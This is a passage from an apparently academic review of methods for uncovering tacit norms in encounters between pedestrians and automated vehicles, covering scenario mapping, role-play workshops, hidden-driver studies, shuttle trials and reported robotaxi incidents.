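Often the only record is a video from a vehicle, and nobody can trace the people in it. Viewers can then stand in for them, some taking the pedestrian's perspective and others the driver's. The researcher should stop the video at each phase boundary and ask viewers what they expect to happen next, because once they know the outcome, they may well believe they had expected it.

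### An invented example

The following encounter is invented. A pedestrian carrying shopping reaches the kerb of a two-lane street with a 30 km/h limit and no marked crossing. An automated vehicle is approaching with one passenger inside. It has legal priority, but it brakes and stops eight metres short of her. After four seconds it rolls forward, just as she puts a foot in the road. She pulls back, the car stops again, and she hurries across.

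The researcher shows both people the video separately. The scores in the table are readings from their lines partway through each phase.

| Phase and opening event | Pedestrian's score and thought | What the pedestrian expects next | Passenger's score and thought | What the passenger expects next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach: the pedestrian reaches the kerb | 0: "I'll let this one past" | The car will drive by | +1: "Nearly home" | The car will keep its speed |
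| Slowing: the car starts to brake | +1: "It's stopping for me" | The car will stop just short of her | 0: "Someone wants to cross" | She will go once the car has stopped |
| Standstill: the car stops | 0: "Why has it stopped back there?" | Someone will get out, or the car will wait for her | −1: "Go on, we've stopped for you" | She will go now |
| Rolling: the car moves forward | −2: "It's going after all" | The car will drive through | 0: "She obviously didn't want to cross" | She will wait until the car has passed |
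| Crossing: the car stops again | −1: "Quick, before it moves" | The car may start again | −1: "She must think we were pushing her" | She will give the car an angry look |

The lines first move in opposite directions when the car brakes, because the pedestrian gains time and the passenger loses some. Both lines then fall while the car stands still. The pedestrian doubts that the car has stopped for her, and the passenger mistakes her doubt for a refusal to cross, a misunderstanding that can lead to deadlock.

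The two lines diverge most when the car rolls forward. The pedestrian's drops by two points and the passenger's rises by one. Asked about this moment, the pedestrian says she had just decided the car was waiting for her, and that it was wrong to set off again. The passenger says the pedestrian had been given plenty of time. In the last phase their scores are the same, but the pedestrian is afraid and the passenger is embarrassed. Without the written thoughts, a researcher could mistake the matching scores for agreement.

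The answers suggest two candidate norms, each of which can be stated so that evidence could count against it.

The first is that on this street, a vehicle that has stopped for a waiting pedestrian stays still until the pedestrian has crossed or waved it on. Her step back is weak evidence for this, since people step back from a moving car whether or not they think the driver has broken a norm. Objections would be stronger evidence. If the norm exists, pedestrians and bystanders should object more often to a driver who stops and then sets off again than to one who never stops, even though both have legal priority. If they object equally often, or hardly ever, the norm probably does not exist on this street.

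The second candidate norm is that pedestrians give up their turn if they have not moved within about three seconds of a vehicle stopping. If so, people should object less to drivers who set off after four seconds than to drivers who set off after one. Pedestrians and drivers who watch the same videos should also roughly agree on the earliest moment the driver may fairly go. Widely scattered answers would count against the norm. Three seconds is only a starting point, and a researcher would have to estimate the actual figure from real encounters.

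The two candidate norms conflict in this encounter. By the fourth second, the vehicle should wait under the first norm but may go under the second. People on foot may hold one norm and people in cars the other. Or most people there may hold a single norm with an exception, such as that the turn lapses only if the pedestrian looks away. A researcher could find out by mapping another encounter in which a pedestrian waited just as long but kept watching the car.

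### Why phases help

People who follow a tacit norm may be unable to answer "What is the rule here?", because they would have to generalise from hundreds of crossings they never thought about. "What did you think the car would do next?" should be easier to answer because it is about a single moment. Anyone about to step into the road had some expectation about the car, even if they didn't put it into words.

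The pedestrian in the invented example says only what she expected of one car and that it was wrong to move. The researcher infers a possible rule from this, that vehicles should stay still until people have crossed. The inference becomes stronger if most people who map similar encounters on that street report the same expectation at the same event.

Phases also make it easier to notice when an expectation failed. The Montana library could compare each step with an agenda, which made forgotten paperwork stand out. The staff had no clear idea of what should happen over the full six months, so the six-month maps had no row for the expected journey. Crossing a road has no agenda either, so participants have to supply the expected journey themselves, which is easier for the next two seconds than for the whole encounter.

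The procedure's weak point is that "expect" is ambiguous. A pedestrian who says "I expected it to stop" may mean that the car was braking hard enough to stop, or that the driver was obliged to stop for her. Only the second meaning is evidence of a norm, so the last step is to ask whether anyone did something wrong. The thoughts beside the line can also help distinguish the two meanings, since surprise suggests that a prediction failed and indignation suggests that someone broke a rule.

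Maps could also help researchers name the hidden states in statistical models like the one Pipkorn and colleagues used. If pedestrians' maps of the same encounters mostly showed doubt during a state labelled "negotiating", researchers would need to reconsider the label.

### Whether the maps surface norms

Bazilinskyy and colleagues credit scenario mapping with "surfacing tacit norms such as hesitation, negotiation, and informal coordination", but these are kinds of behaviour rather than norms. A norm would specify what people expect when, for example, somebody hesitates at a zebra crossing. The published results include nothing that specific.

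It is also unclear how much the maps contributed. In the published account, the videos and the mapping helped the group identify scenarios, while the points about norms came from its discussion. Specialists already knew those points. In 2017, Terken and Debargha Dey, one of the organisers, had argued that motion matters more than eye contact. Researchers who knew that literature could have reached the same conclusions without the maps. No group watched the same videos without mapping them, so there is nothing to compare the result with.

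The participants' expertise creates another problem. Fifteen people who came to a conference on vehicle interfaces already have a vocabulary for encounters in traffic, and may write "negotiating priority" where most pedestrians would think "is he going or not?" Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that they held a single workshop, that most participants were academics and that the organisers chose the topics in advance, and they describe their proposed research directions as "conceptual and untested".

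Participants drew the lines to show how they thought each road user felt. As far as the published account indicates, none of the lines came from the road users themselves. Inferring feelings in this way is common in journey mapping. Among the papers that Følstad and Kvale reviewed, five included assessments of customers' experience in their maps. One used customers' own ratings, and in the other four, researchers interpreted interviews or observations. The University of Glasgow's guide warns against assuming emotions and recommends using people's own words.

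In *Using Student-Experience Mapping in Academic Programs*, Howard (2022) sets a stricter standard. His students at Clemson University followed seven steps to advise the School of Architecture on redesigning its website, and drew their map only at the sixth, after analysing web traffic and interviewing users. He wanted them to learn that such maps come at the end of a long research process. He also considers the map a by-product and thinks the greatest value lies in the experience of making it. *Journey Mapping*, a guide from the American research organisation MITRE, also describes filling in the map as often the most valuable part. This is useful for a design team that wants to understand pedestrians better, but less so for research on norms, which needs a result that people who did not take part in the mapping can check.

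Even a line drawn by the pedestrian herself may not match what she did. *Lightweight Journey Mapping* (2016) points out that surveys and interviews can miss differences between what customers report and how they behave. The mistaken beliefs about eye contact in the study by AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that the same is true of pedestrians. Because a map can record false memories, any norm inferred from it has to be checked against observed crossings.

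The gap between two people's lines is hard to interpret because one person's −1 on the scale may be another's −2. The timing and direction of a change are safer to compare. A continuous line also has a value at every instant, even when the person felt nothing in particular. A single scale cannot separate fear from annoyance, though the two point to different explanations.

Combining many maps can hide the differences a researcher is looking for. Følstad and Kvale found that published maps nearly always describe common or typical experiences, even when the data came from individuals. If one pedestrian rates their feeling +2 because a car waited and another rates theirs −2 because a car set off again, the average is zero. A researcher could instead group maps by what the vehicle did and keep the exceptions.

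What researchers learn also depends on whom they interview. Howard's students could interview only people already admitted to the architecture school, so they learned nothing about applicants who had seen the website and gone elsewhere. A researcher who stops people on the far side of a road will also miss everyone who gave up and walked on to the next crossing. Those pedestrians may know the most about cars that don't wait.

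The Stanford charts do not solve the problem of what to draw for an automated vehicle, which has no emotions. Charting the passenger's emotions instead, as in the invented example, fills the space but changes what the line means. A human driver's impatience can explain why a car rolled forward, but a passenger's can do so only if the passenger can influence the vehicle.

The service blueprint, a format from service design, suits this case better. Følstad and Kvale describe it as a relative of the journey map that also records what the provider does out of the customer's sight. For an automated vehicle, that record could come from its logs and show what it had detected, how it predicted the pedestrian would move, and what it planned to do next. In the invented encounter, the log might show that after four seconds the software had reclassified the pedestrian as someone who would not cross.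 She had just decided that the car was waiting for her. That mismatch would explain the false start, but neither emotion line shows it.

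## Other ways to draw out norms, and how to check them

Scenario mapping starts from an observed encounter. Researchers have also asked people to invent an encounter, take part in one, or explain one they had just been in. All of these methods produce claims about what people expect of each other, which researchers then have to check on a street.

### Building an encounter from tokens

*Exploring Holistic HMI Design for Automated Vehicles* (Dong, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop at the 2023 AutomotiveUI conference in Ingolstadt, Germany. Twelve researchers and practitioners split into three groups, and each group built one encounter involving an automated vehicle, its passenger and a pedestrian. They answered four questions about each of four topics, which were the users, the vehicle, the setting and the interaction. For example, they decided what the pedestrian was doing and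 in what state of mind. Participants took turns writing keywords on a token and laying it on the table. They then removed contradictions, such as a heatwave in winter, and turned the tokens into a story.

Because a different person answered each question, nobody could retell a familiar scene. This may be why the stories differ so much from the usual experiment, in which an alert pedestrian faces a fast-moving car. In one story, rain has brought city traffic to a standstill while a stressed pedestrian talks on the phone and the passenger watches a video. In another, a woman listens to a podcast while walking along a slippery mountain road. Dong and colleagues note that most research on how automated vehicles communicate deals with fast, risky traffic, although a vehicle's movement is harder to interpret when it is barely moving.

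The tokens help people find neglected situations but reveal little about norms. None of the questions asked what one party expected of the other, or who ought to go first. All three groups designed alerts that grew stronger when people failed to react. One group did decide that the passenger and pedestrian in the traffic jam had no need to deal with each other unless the vehicle could not handle the situation. This is a judgement about proper behaviour, but it was made by specialists about people they had invented.

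### Standing in someone else's place

In *Incorporating Multiple Users' Perspectives in HMI Design for Automated Vehicles*, Gao, Verstegen and colleagues (2024) put 12 people at a real T-junction beside an empty car park at Eindhoven University of Technology. In groups of four, they played a pedestrian, a cyclist, the driver of an ordinary car and the passenger of a car made to look automated. They imagined being late for a work meeting. For one minute they looked around and acted as if about to move off, while both cars stood still. Then they filled in a questionnaire and swapped roles, until everyone had played all four.

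The researchers counted how often the answers mentioned various themes:

| Role | Waiting or slowing down | Wanting eye contact | Wanting to know the automated vehicle's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Cyclist | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Driver | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Passenger | 6 | 1 | 10 |

Participants also mentioned going or speeding up most often in the driver's role, eight times, and never in the passenger's role. The method's great advantage is that the same 12 people filled every role, so these differences can't be due to more cautious people happening to be the pedestrians. But the counts are of remarks, not people, and Gao and colleagues warn against treating them as a definitive comparison.

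The researchers suggest that drivers were more willing to go because they are better protected and because traffic rules should let them drive straight on. The difference between these reasons matters for research on norms, because a pedestrian who waits out of fear may still believe that the driver ought to stop. The researchers could have distinguished between them by asking people in the pedestrian's role whether a driver who stopped would be doing them a favour.

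Neither car moved, so the exercise could not show how people interpret braking or a step forward. All 12 participants agreed that changing places helped them understand the scene as a whole, which is a reason to use the exercise to prepare designers. However, people can feel that they understand a driver and still be wrong about what the driver would do.

### Toy cars, a hidden driver and acting

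*Designing for social experiences with and within autonomous vehicles* (Strömberg, Pettersson and colleagues, 2018) describes a workshop where 18 researchers and practitioners tried several methods. Staff from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and their partners ran it at a conference in 2016. One group first crossed a road outdoors in front of a car whose driver was hidden behind a false seat. Indoors, they then rebuilt traffic scenes on a play mat with toy cars and clay pedestrians, and filmed each scene on their phones from the different road users' viewpoints.

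The walk outside quickly led the group to ask what a pedestrian needs to know from such a car. The toys then let them add cyclists and more vehicles without risk. A second group discussed shared travel in general terms at first, but their ideas became much more specific once they sat down in a car outlined on the floor and began to act. A third group worked from cards that compared the vehicle and its user to pairs such as a horse and rider, and its discussion remained abstract.

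Strömberg and colleagues conclude that people need a concrete situation and objects to handle. However, the groups had different subjects and the organisers did not run a controlled comparison, so the group with the cards may just have had the hardest task. None of the groups was looking for norms, and the one that had met the disguised car went on to design a windscreen display. Still, the disguised car and the toys could work well together. Researchers could watch what people do in front of the car before they have had time to explain it, then ask them to show with the toys what they think everyone should have done.

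*Beyond Driving*, the 2026 study that used a journey canvas, makes the fullest case for acting, quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We know more than we can tell." Nine people wrote scripts for future journeys, performed two each in a mock-up cabin surrounded by projected streets, and then reviewed the recording with an interviewer. Several participants gripped their seats and leaned back when they imagined the vehicle accelerating, although they knew it was stationary. They might never have mentioned this in an ordinary interview.

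They were all playing passengers, so the results don't cover crossings. The argument should apply to pedestrians too, since stepping back from a kerb is at least as automatic as gripping a seat. A warning from the same study should also apply. The researchers first assumed that participants who kept looking around were watching the road, but interviews showed that they were mostly curious about the virtual scenery. Anyone who films people acting out a crossing should therefore play the recording back to them and ask about each gesture before treating it as evidence.

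### Interviews at the kerb

Pedestrians who have just crossed are best placed to explain the crossing. In *Designing for Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Rothmüller, Rasmussen and Vendelbo-Larsen (2018) describe fieldwork they did in Leeds as master's students. They worked alongside interACT, the European project that produced the counts from Leeds, Munich and Athens. At the Leeds junction, they observed and sketched 34 interactions and interviewed the pedestrians immediately afterwards.

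While testing the project's checklist, the students noticed that pedestrians often crossed between slow-moving cars in dense traffic, and that open signalling was more common there. They built their study around this scenario, whereas the project had chosen its scenarios through discussions among its partners.

They charted one pedestrian's decision as a sequence of six things that had held the person's attention, including eye contact with the driver and a wave. Each gave rise to an expectation, and the pedestrian became more certain about crossing each time an expectation came true. Another case was a near-accident in which a man had walked in front of a car that he expected to stop. The interviews also showed that slowing alone was sometimes not enough in dense traffic. Pedestrians did not always recognise that a car was slowing, and they wanted to know whether the driver was slowing for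 them or for something else. They judged this partly by whether the driver seemed to have noticed them.

This brought the students into a dispute with data scientists at the University of Leeds, who had concluded from the project's checklists that a pedestrian's gaze matters but eye contact with the driver does not. Rothmüller and colleagues, who had filled in some of those checklists, objected that observers had ticked "looked at driver" only when it was very clear, and "looked at vehicle" otherwise. The checklists recorded what someone standing nearby could see, and nobody had asked the pedestrians what they had relied on.

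Small percentages are similarly hard to interpret. One of the project's charts showed drivers looking at pedestrians in 6% of cases and gesturing in 1%. A designer could infer that gestures hardly matter, or that the rare cases with gestures are those where people most need help. More counting would not show which inference is right. But interviews can also mislead, because pedestrians can sincerely report eye contact they could not have had, as the windscreen photographs suggested. The students' sample was also small and came from a single junction beside a university.

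### Turning a claim into a prediction

The Stanford group claims that pedestrians cross or hesitate because of a vehicle's subtle movements. This is almost impossible to refute as stated, because the vehicle makes some movement before nearly every crossing. A candidate norm based on the claim has to be more specific. For example, on a street without a marked crossing, a driver who slows early and gently for someone at the kerb has given that person the first turn and should not take it back.

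This leads to two predictions. First, when the car is equally far away in time, pedestrians should set off more readily after early, gentle braking than after late, firm braking. Second, pedestrians and bystanders should object more to a driver who slows early and then speeds up than to one who never slows. If only the first prediction holds, gentle braking is a useful cue but not part of a norm. Researchers should write down both predictions, and define "early" and "gentle" in numbers, before they look at any recordings. Otherwise they can easily see hesitation wherever it would support the theory.

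### Coding the street

The next step is to look for the pattern in ordinary traffic, either from the pavement or on video. *Validating a methodology for understanding pedestrian–vehicle interactions* (Madigan, Lee and Merat, 2021) compared the two methods. Observers on the pavement in Leeds coded 50 encounters as they happened. Two other people later coded the same encounters from rooftop camera footage, using the same checklist of movements, looks and gestures.

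The two sets of codes agreed 82% of the time, above the researchers' minimum of 70%. The figure is inflated because it counts a box that both sides left empty as an agreement, and most boxes were empty. The pavement observers ticked about 19% of them and the video coders about 16%. Two people ticking boxes at random at those rates would agree about 71% of the time (0.19 × 0.16 + 0.81 × 0.84).

The disagreements between pavement observers and video coders are more useful. Pavement observers more often recorded that a pedestrian had slowed down, while video coders more often recorded a steady pace. For the vehicle's approach, pavement observers ticked 18% of the boxes and video coders 8%. Pavement observers were also more willing to say where a driver was looking or why a car had slowed. The rooftop camera showed faces poorly and missed part of the approach. But the video coders could rewind,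 which made them better judges of order and timing.

Madigan and colleagues think the video quality hid small changes in speed. People on the pavement may also have seen some slowing because they expected it. Either way, the two kinds of observer differ over hesitation, which is the subject of the candidate norm. A study of this norm should therefore measure speeds from a sharper, lower camera and use people on the pavement to judge whom a driver was slowing for. It should also add boxes to the checklist for marking horns and hand movements as thanks or protest, because the checklist currently records only that they occurred and so cannot be used to test the second prediction.

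Evidence from Leeds already shows that the norm needs one change. Vehicles there often slowed for other traffic, so slowing can count as an offer only if nothing else obviously explains it.

### Testing on a real crossing and a virtual one

Street recordings cannot show that gentle braking causes people to cross because, for instance, a driver may brake early for a pedestrian who already looks determined. An experimenter can remove this problem by fixing how the car brakes. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with 18 people at a marked crossing at the University of Alcalá in Spain, and again in a virtual copy of the crossing.

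An automated car approached at 30 km/h and slowed at either 0.9 or 1.8 m/s², so it needed about 39 or 19 metres to stop. Participants stood with their backs to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 metres away. An external display was on in half of the test runs.

With gentle braking, people decided to cross when the car was further away, on both the real road and the virtual one. The extra distance may largely result from how the car slowed down, so it may support the candidate norm less than it first appears to. Three seconds after reaching 39 metres, a car that began braking there would be about 19 metres away, while one that kept its speed until 19 metres would be about 15 metres away. A person who took the same time to decide in both cases would therefore have had more space in front of the car that braked gently. When the display was off, decision times did not differ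 significantly between the two kinds of braking.

People's feelings are better evidence. On the real crossing, participants felt safer when the car braked gently. In virtual reality with the display off, that difference was not significant, so a team using only virtual reality might have dismissed an effect that held on the road. Martín Serrano and colleagues found other differences between the two settings. With the display off, participants in virtual reality felt less safe and let the car come closer before they decided to cross. They also watched the car for longer as they walked, whether the display was on or off. When the car braked firmly, the display led people to cross earlier in virtual reality but not on the real crossing.

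*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2021) cites research that found the opposite bias, with people taking more risks in virtual reality because nothing could injure them. It also cites findings that people in virtual reality overestimate vehicle speeds and accept less time before the car arrives. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the same short distance to a car can indicate boldness in one experiment and caution in another. Stepping out close to a car that will not stop is risky, but a pedestrian who steps out close to a car that is already stopping has usually waited.

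A bigger limitation is that researchers have simulated a narrow range of encounters. Of the 31 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, published between 2010 and 2020, 29 paired one pedestrian with one vehicle, and only two included places where the right of way was undefined. In five of the 31, the vehicle slowed down in every trial, which can teach participants to expect it. The Alcalá experiment has a similar drawback, because the car stopped in every run after the warm-up.

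Informal rules should be easiest to detect where the law gives no answer. *eHMI for All* includes a junction without signs or lights where the rules require each of three vehicles to wait for another. If most people resolved this deadlock the same way, they would probably be relying on a shared expectation. To test the candidate norm, researchers could have a virtual car slow down gently and then speed up again, which would be too dangerous on a real street. They could then ask participants and observers whether the car had done anything wrong.

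### Keep, revise or drop

On the evidence so far, the candidate norm should be revised to apply only where nothing else explains the car's slowing. The behavioural prediction has weak support, from people who felt safer at a marked crossing, and nobody has tested the prediction about objections. If people object no more to a driver who slows and then speeds up than to one who never slows, researchers should drop the norm and keep gentle braking as a cue. They should also test the revised norm on new encounters, because the revision was based on the Leeds evidence, which therefore cannot also confirm it.

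### Who takes part

People left out of a workshop have no influence on which norms researchers go on to test. The Ingolstadt and Chalmers groups consisted of specialists. Strömberg and colleagues left out ordinary users partly to keep the exercise manageable and partly because it was unclear who the users would be. In Eindhoven, 11 of the 12 participants were under 30, and all could drive. The 18 people at Alcalá were aged 24 to 62 and had normal mobility.

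Older people did appear in Ingolstadt, but as characters in the stories. One featured an old woman so absorbed in videos on her phone that she missed the shuttle's warnings. At the Chalmers workshop, the group in the pretend car had clothes and props for playing children and older people. Other participants worried that the windscreen display might not work for children, or for anyone else not directly in front of it. The group that designed the display also recognised that it did not yet cater for people with impaired vision.

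The checking stage has the same gap. The Leeds checklist has boxes for a pedestrian's estimated age and for distractions such as headphones, but none for a wheelchair, a walking frame or a white cane. It also allows only one age per group, so an observer cannot record the ages of both a parent and a small child.

A few studies have recruited some of these people. Tran and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment by Deb and colleagues in which children made hasty, risky crossings when the vehicle was fast and the gap was small, while adults behaved normally. A child who steps out as a car begins to slow may not be responding to the car giving way, so researchers should analyse such crossings separately.

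The participants in *Beyond Driving* included a 70-year-old man and a student with a mobility impairment. The man expected to worry less in an automated vehicle because he once had a taxi driver who fell asleep. The student needed a smooth ride to avoid pain, and said that cameras could not give her the sense of security that another person does. Both spoke as passengers, and two people cannot represent all older or disabled people.

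The candidate norm shows why such people should take part from the start. It depends on the pedestrian seeing a car slow gently, which a blind person cannot do. Someone with a walking frame may see the offer but need longer to set off than the driver expects, and the driver may mistake the delay for a refusal. A group of young drivers could easily agree on the norm without thinking of either case.

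## What happened when automated vehicles met these norms

An automated vehicle might disrupt a negotiation with a pedestrian because its driver's seat is empty or because of how its software drives. Wizard-of-Oz studies help separate these causes because a hidden human drives a vehicle whose driver's seat looks empty. Shuttles with a steward on board come closer to operating without human help in these negotiations, and robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, come closest.

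### Hidden drivers

Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a costume that looked like a car seat, which has since become the most common disguise in such studies. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) reports that pedestrians in this and similar studies noticed that they couldn't see a driver in about 80–90% of encounters. Fewer people would probably notice on an ordinary street, because experimenters often made their vehicles conspicuous. Moore and colleagues (2019), who ran one of these studies, thought few people would have noticed without the props.

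People can also report an empty seat when someone is sitting in it. In an experiment by Hensch and colleagues (2020), 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver. When a driver was visible, only 52% correctly said there was one, presumably because of glare on the windscreen.

Berge and colleagues tested cyclists, who pass more quickly than pedestrians and have to watch the path. On a fenced-off route at Delft University of Technology, 37 people rode past an approaching Toyota four times. The researchers had the car drive at about 10 km/h and stop 1.5 metres from the cycle path to make its intentions ambiguous. In two of the four encounters, the driver was hidden in a seat costume. In interviews afterwards, 30% of the cyclists mentioned the missing driver without prompting. The researchers then told them that the car could drive itself and asked them to call out whether anyone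 was at the wheel. Their answers were correct 93% of the time.

The cyclists could evidently see the driver's seat but mostly had no reason to check it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the area in front of the car while it was far away, and towards the windscreen only as it came closer. This fits the evidence that pedestrians get information from a car's motion before they get it from the driver.

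Pedestrians who notice that a car looks automated do not necessarily cross differently. In *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017) put a fake driver behind the wheel, who read a newspaper in some trials, while the passenger drove with a joystick. Most participants believed that the car was driving itself at least some of the time, and many said its appearance had influenced them. But the gaps they would accept and the stress they reported did not differ significantly from those with an ordinary car. The road was closed to other traffic, so they may have felt safe regardless of how the car looked.

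Harkin and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning automated vehicles*, used the method in real traffic, where the vehicle turned at a junction with traffic lights. Slowing is especially ambiguous during a turn because a driver has to slow down whether or not they mean to give way. Lee and Domeyer report that people started to cross sooner in front of the apparently driverless vehicle than in front of an ordinary one. They also turned their heads towards it more often, while crossing and afterwards. They did not report feeling less safe, and only 18.7% correctly identified the vehicle as automated.

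Oddly, behaviour changed even though few people knew what they were looking at. The minority who noticed may account for the whole difference, or others may have sensed something unusual without working out what it was. The hidden driver may also have taken the turn slightly differently. Harkin and colleagues found that the vehicle's motion influenced behaviour particularly strongly, so even a small difference in driving could matter.

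Participants' prior knowledge also affects the results. Mohammad and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee and Domeyer summarise, made automated and human-driven cars move identically in a driving simulator and found no difference in how people overtook them. They noted that studies that told participants about automation tended to find differences, while those that did not often found none. An empty driver's seat therefore seems to have a modest effect as long as a competent human controls the car. If people have much more trouble with real automated vehicles, the likelier cause is how those vehicles move.

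### Slow shuttles in Denmark and London

*Automated shuttles and ‘negotiation in motion’* (Villadsen, Lanng and Hougaard, 2023) combines evidence from three trials in Denmark. The shuttles drove themselves along fixed routes, but each carried a steward who could take over with a joystick, so they were not fully automated.

| Trial | Route | Top speed | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital lobby, 2018 | 350 m indoors | 3.6 km/h | Patients, visitors and staff |
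| University campus, 2021 | 3 km of road | 15 km/h | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Suburban path in Aalborg, 2020–21 | 2.1 km | 18 km/h | Pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders, many of them young |

The researchers observed for 23 days, spoke informally to more than 200 people, and drew on stewards' logs, questionnaires and video. A shuttle slowed or stopped whenever its sensors detected an unmapped object, such as a person or a parked car, inside a safety zone whose size depended on the shuttle's speed. It could not leave its route to go around the object.

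People could not see this zone and often misjudged it. Cyclists who overtook the shuttle and pulled in within three metres of it triggered emergency braking, even though they were riding away. In the hospital, patients queuing slightly over the edge of the shuttle's lane made it stop some metres away and did not seem to realise why. A pedestrian on the campus objected when the steward gestured to her to keep her distance: "Ordinary cars just bet that no one jumps out in front of them." Her complaint implies a norm that people walking normally at the side of the road need do nothing more, and that drivers should trust them to stay there.

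The shuttles were just as bad at going first when others let them. At one campus stop, other drivers waited for the shuttle to go, but it moved back and forth without setting off. The steward described the drivers as friendly at first and then incredulous. On the Aalborg path, people unsure what a shuttle would do sometimes stopped near it, which made it stop too. "So we are holding back for each other," one steward reported. The deadlock arose without any disagreement about who should go first.

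The stewards often had to do the negotiating. They gestured to people, rang a bell, or held the shuttle at a stop while cyclists went by. Without a steward, many of the encounters with people would have lasted longer. On the campus, stewards recorded switching to manual control because of an obstacle at least 1,718 times in 1,740 hours, about once an hour. Most of the obstacles were badly parked cars and roadworks, so the figure mainly measures the shuttle's inability to steer around them.

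Villadsen and colleagues point out that the shuttles were predictable because they followed fixed rules, yet people at first found them unpredictable. Someone who makes room for a vehicle expects it to use the space, but a shuttle that responds only to distance doesn't account for what people seem about to do.

With practice, people learned how the shuttle behaved. Contractors who often visited the campus began driving less aggressively because they knew that a stopped shuttle took time to restart. Most people kept their distance where there was space. One Aalborg cyclist pulled in well ahead of the shuttle because "we don't want to bother the bus", which sounds more like consideration than fear. Regular users may have been forming a norm of leaving the shuttle alone. Another rider thought the cyclists who swore at it probably didn't go that way often.

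The Danish trials cannot show whether faster, more capable vehicles would have the same problems. The researchers suspect that some will persist, because a vehicle can sense where people are without understanding what they expect.

People in London were also cautious. Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, observed 330 people near automated shuttle pods in a space shared by vehicles, pedestrians, joggers and cyclists. People who were bold at the start of a crossing encounter tended to become less so, and people mostly gave way when they and a pod were passing each other. In a separate survey of 267 people about imaginary encounters, respondents did not think pedestrians would be less vulnerable around automated vehicles.

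Hulse concluded that people were not taking undue risks and seemed somewhat uncertain and uncomfortable. That is good for safety, at least in the short term, but she also raised concerns about mobility. If people on foot keep making way, a space designed to favour them partly loses its purpose. In the Leeds car park, by contrast, pedestrians usually went ahead of human drivers, although the two sites are too different to compare directly.

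### A family at the kerb

Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen's *The Halting Problem* (2023) examines self-driving cars on ordinary American streets. The study used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from inside the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The researchers studied short sequences closely and found that the cars had particular trouble with yielding, both in deciding when to stop and in recognising that someone had stopped for them.

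In one sequence, a family of four wants to cross a residential street that has no marked crossing:

1. The family stands at the kerb as the car approaches.
2. The car slows down.
3. The two adults wave it on.
4. The car stops right beside them and stays there for 11 seconds.
5. The family starts to walk across.
6. The car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement.
7. A person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

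The encounter should have ended at the third step, when the adults offered to wait. A human driver who saw the gesture could have driven on, perhaps raising a hand in thanks. Instead the car stopped, and the longer it stood there, the more it seemed to be insisting that the family go first. They eventually did, though the car may not have stopped in order to yield.

The passenger's apology is evidence that the car did something wrong by local standards, not just something surprising. The passenger was not driving and nobody had asked them to explain the car's behaviour, but they still felt that someone owed the family an apology. This supports the candidate norm that a vehicle that has stopped for pedestrians should stay still until they have crossed. However, this is only one case, and the passenger may have been apologising for the fright.

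Brown blames the cars' inability to understand social signals. The video cannot show whether this car failed to detect the wave, misclassified it or had no way to act on it. The collection also cannot show how often such incidents happen, because people choose which videos to upload and uneventful crossings attract few viewers.

More recent filming suggests that the problem goes beyond gestures. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes American four-way stops, where drivers work out who arrived first. Self-driving cars stop and wait a long time before setting off. When one does, another driver sometimes sets off at the same moment, and the car stops again. The explicit rule at these junctions largely matches the informal rule that whoever arrives first goes first, so the software does not have to infer an unwritten norm. But knowing the rule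 does not help much if the car waits so long that its turn appears to have lapsed.

A human driver might resolve this with a gesture, the horn or a glance. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, reports that the cars in his recordings most often responded to unusual situations by stopping, including when another driver was slow to enter a junction and when a traffic cone was slightly out of place. Other road users still have to interpret a stop, even if it looks like a safe default. Hannah Pelikan, a researcher at Linköping University who filmed shuttle buses for the same project, points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode".

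### Robotaxis and pedestrians at crosswalks

By August 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was deploying cars in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). People have complained that its cars are too cautious, but also that they are not cautious enough.

The columnist Geoffrey Fowler challenged Waymo over cars that did not stop for him at crosswalks. Slashdot's *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks* quotes the company's explanation that the decision to stop depends on "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, and on the speed and proximity of other vehicles. A car might also not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. Fowler objected that California law requires drivers to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, regardless of what a company's software predicts.

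Waymo's approach resembles that of the human drivers in Crowley-Koch and colleagues' study, who seldom yielded unless the pedestrian signalled. Considering neighbouring cars may also be safer, since a pedestrian who crosses when one car yields could walk in front of a car in the next lane. But a pedestrian's forward motion is an unreliable sign of intent, since many who want to cross slow down or wait until they see that a car is stopping. A car that stops only when pedestrians step forward will drive past these hesitant pedestrians, who most need it to stop.

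Informal and legal priority differ here, so a car that copies local drivers will fit into traffic but will sometimes go first when the law gives the pedestrian priority. A human driver who does this can see the pedestrian's anger and feel ashamed, whereas a company that writes the behaviour into software applies it at every crosswalk where its cars drive.

The risks of copying human drivers are clearer around school buses, where the law does not allow negotiation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Texas officials documented at least 19 incidents in one school year of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some while children were getting on or off. Waymo recalled its software. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* links the failures to an effort to make the cars drive more assertively,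 which appears to have taught them some dangerous human habits. That explanation is plausible but unproven. Waymo told Fox Business that software updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

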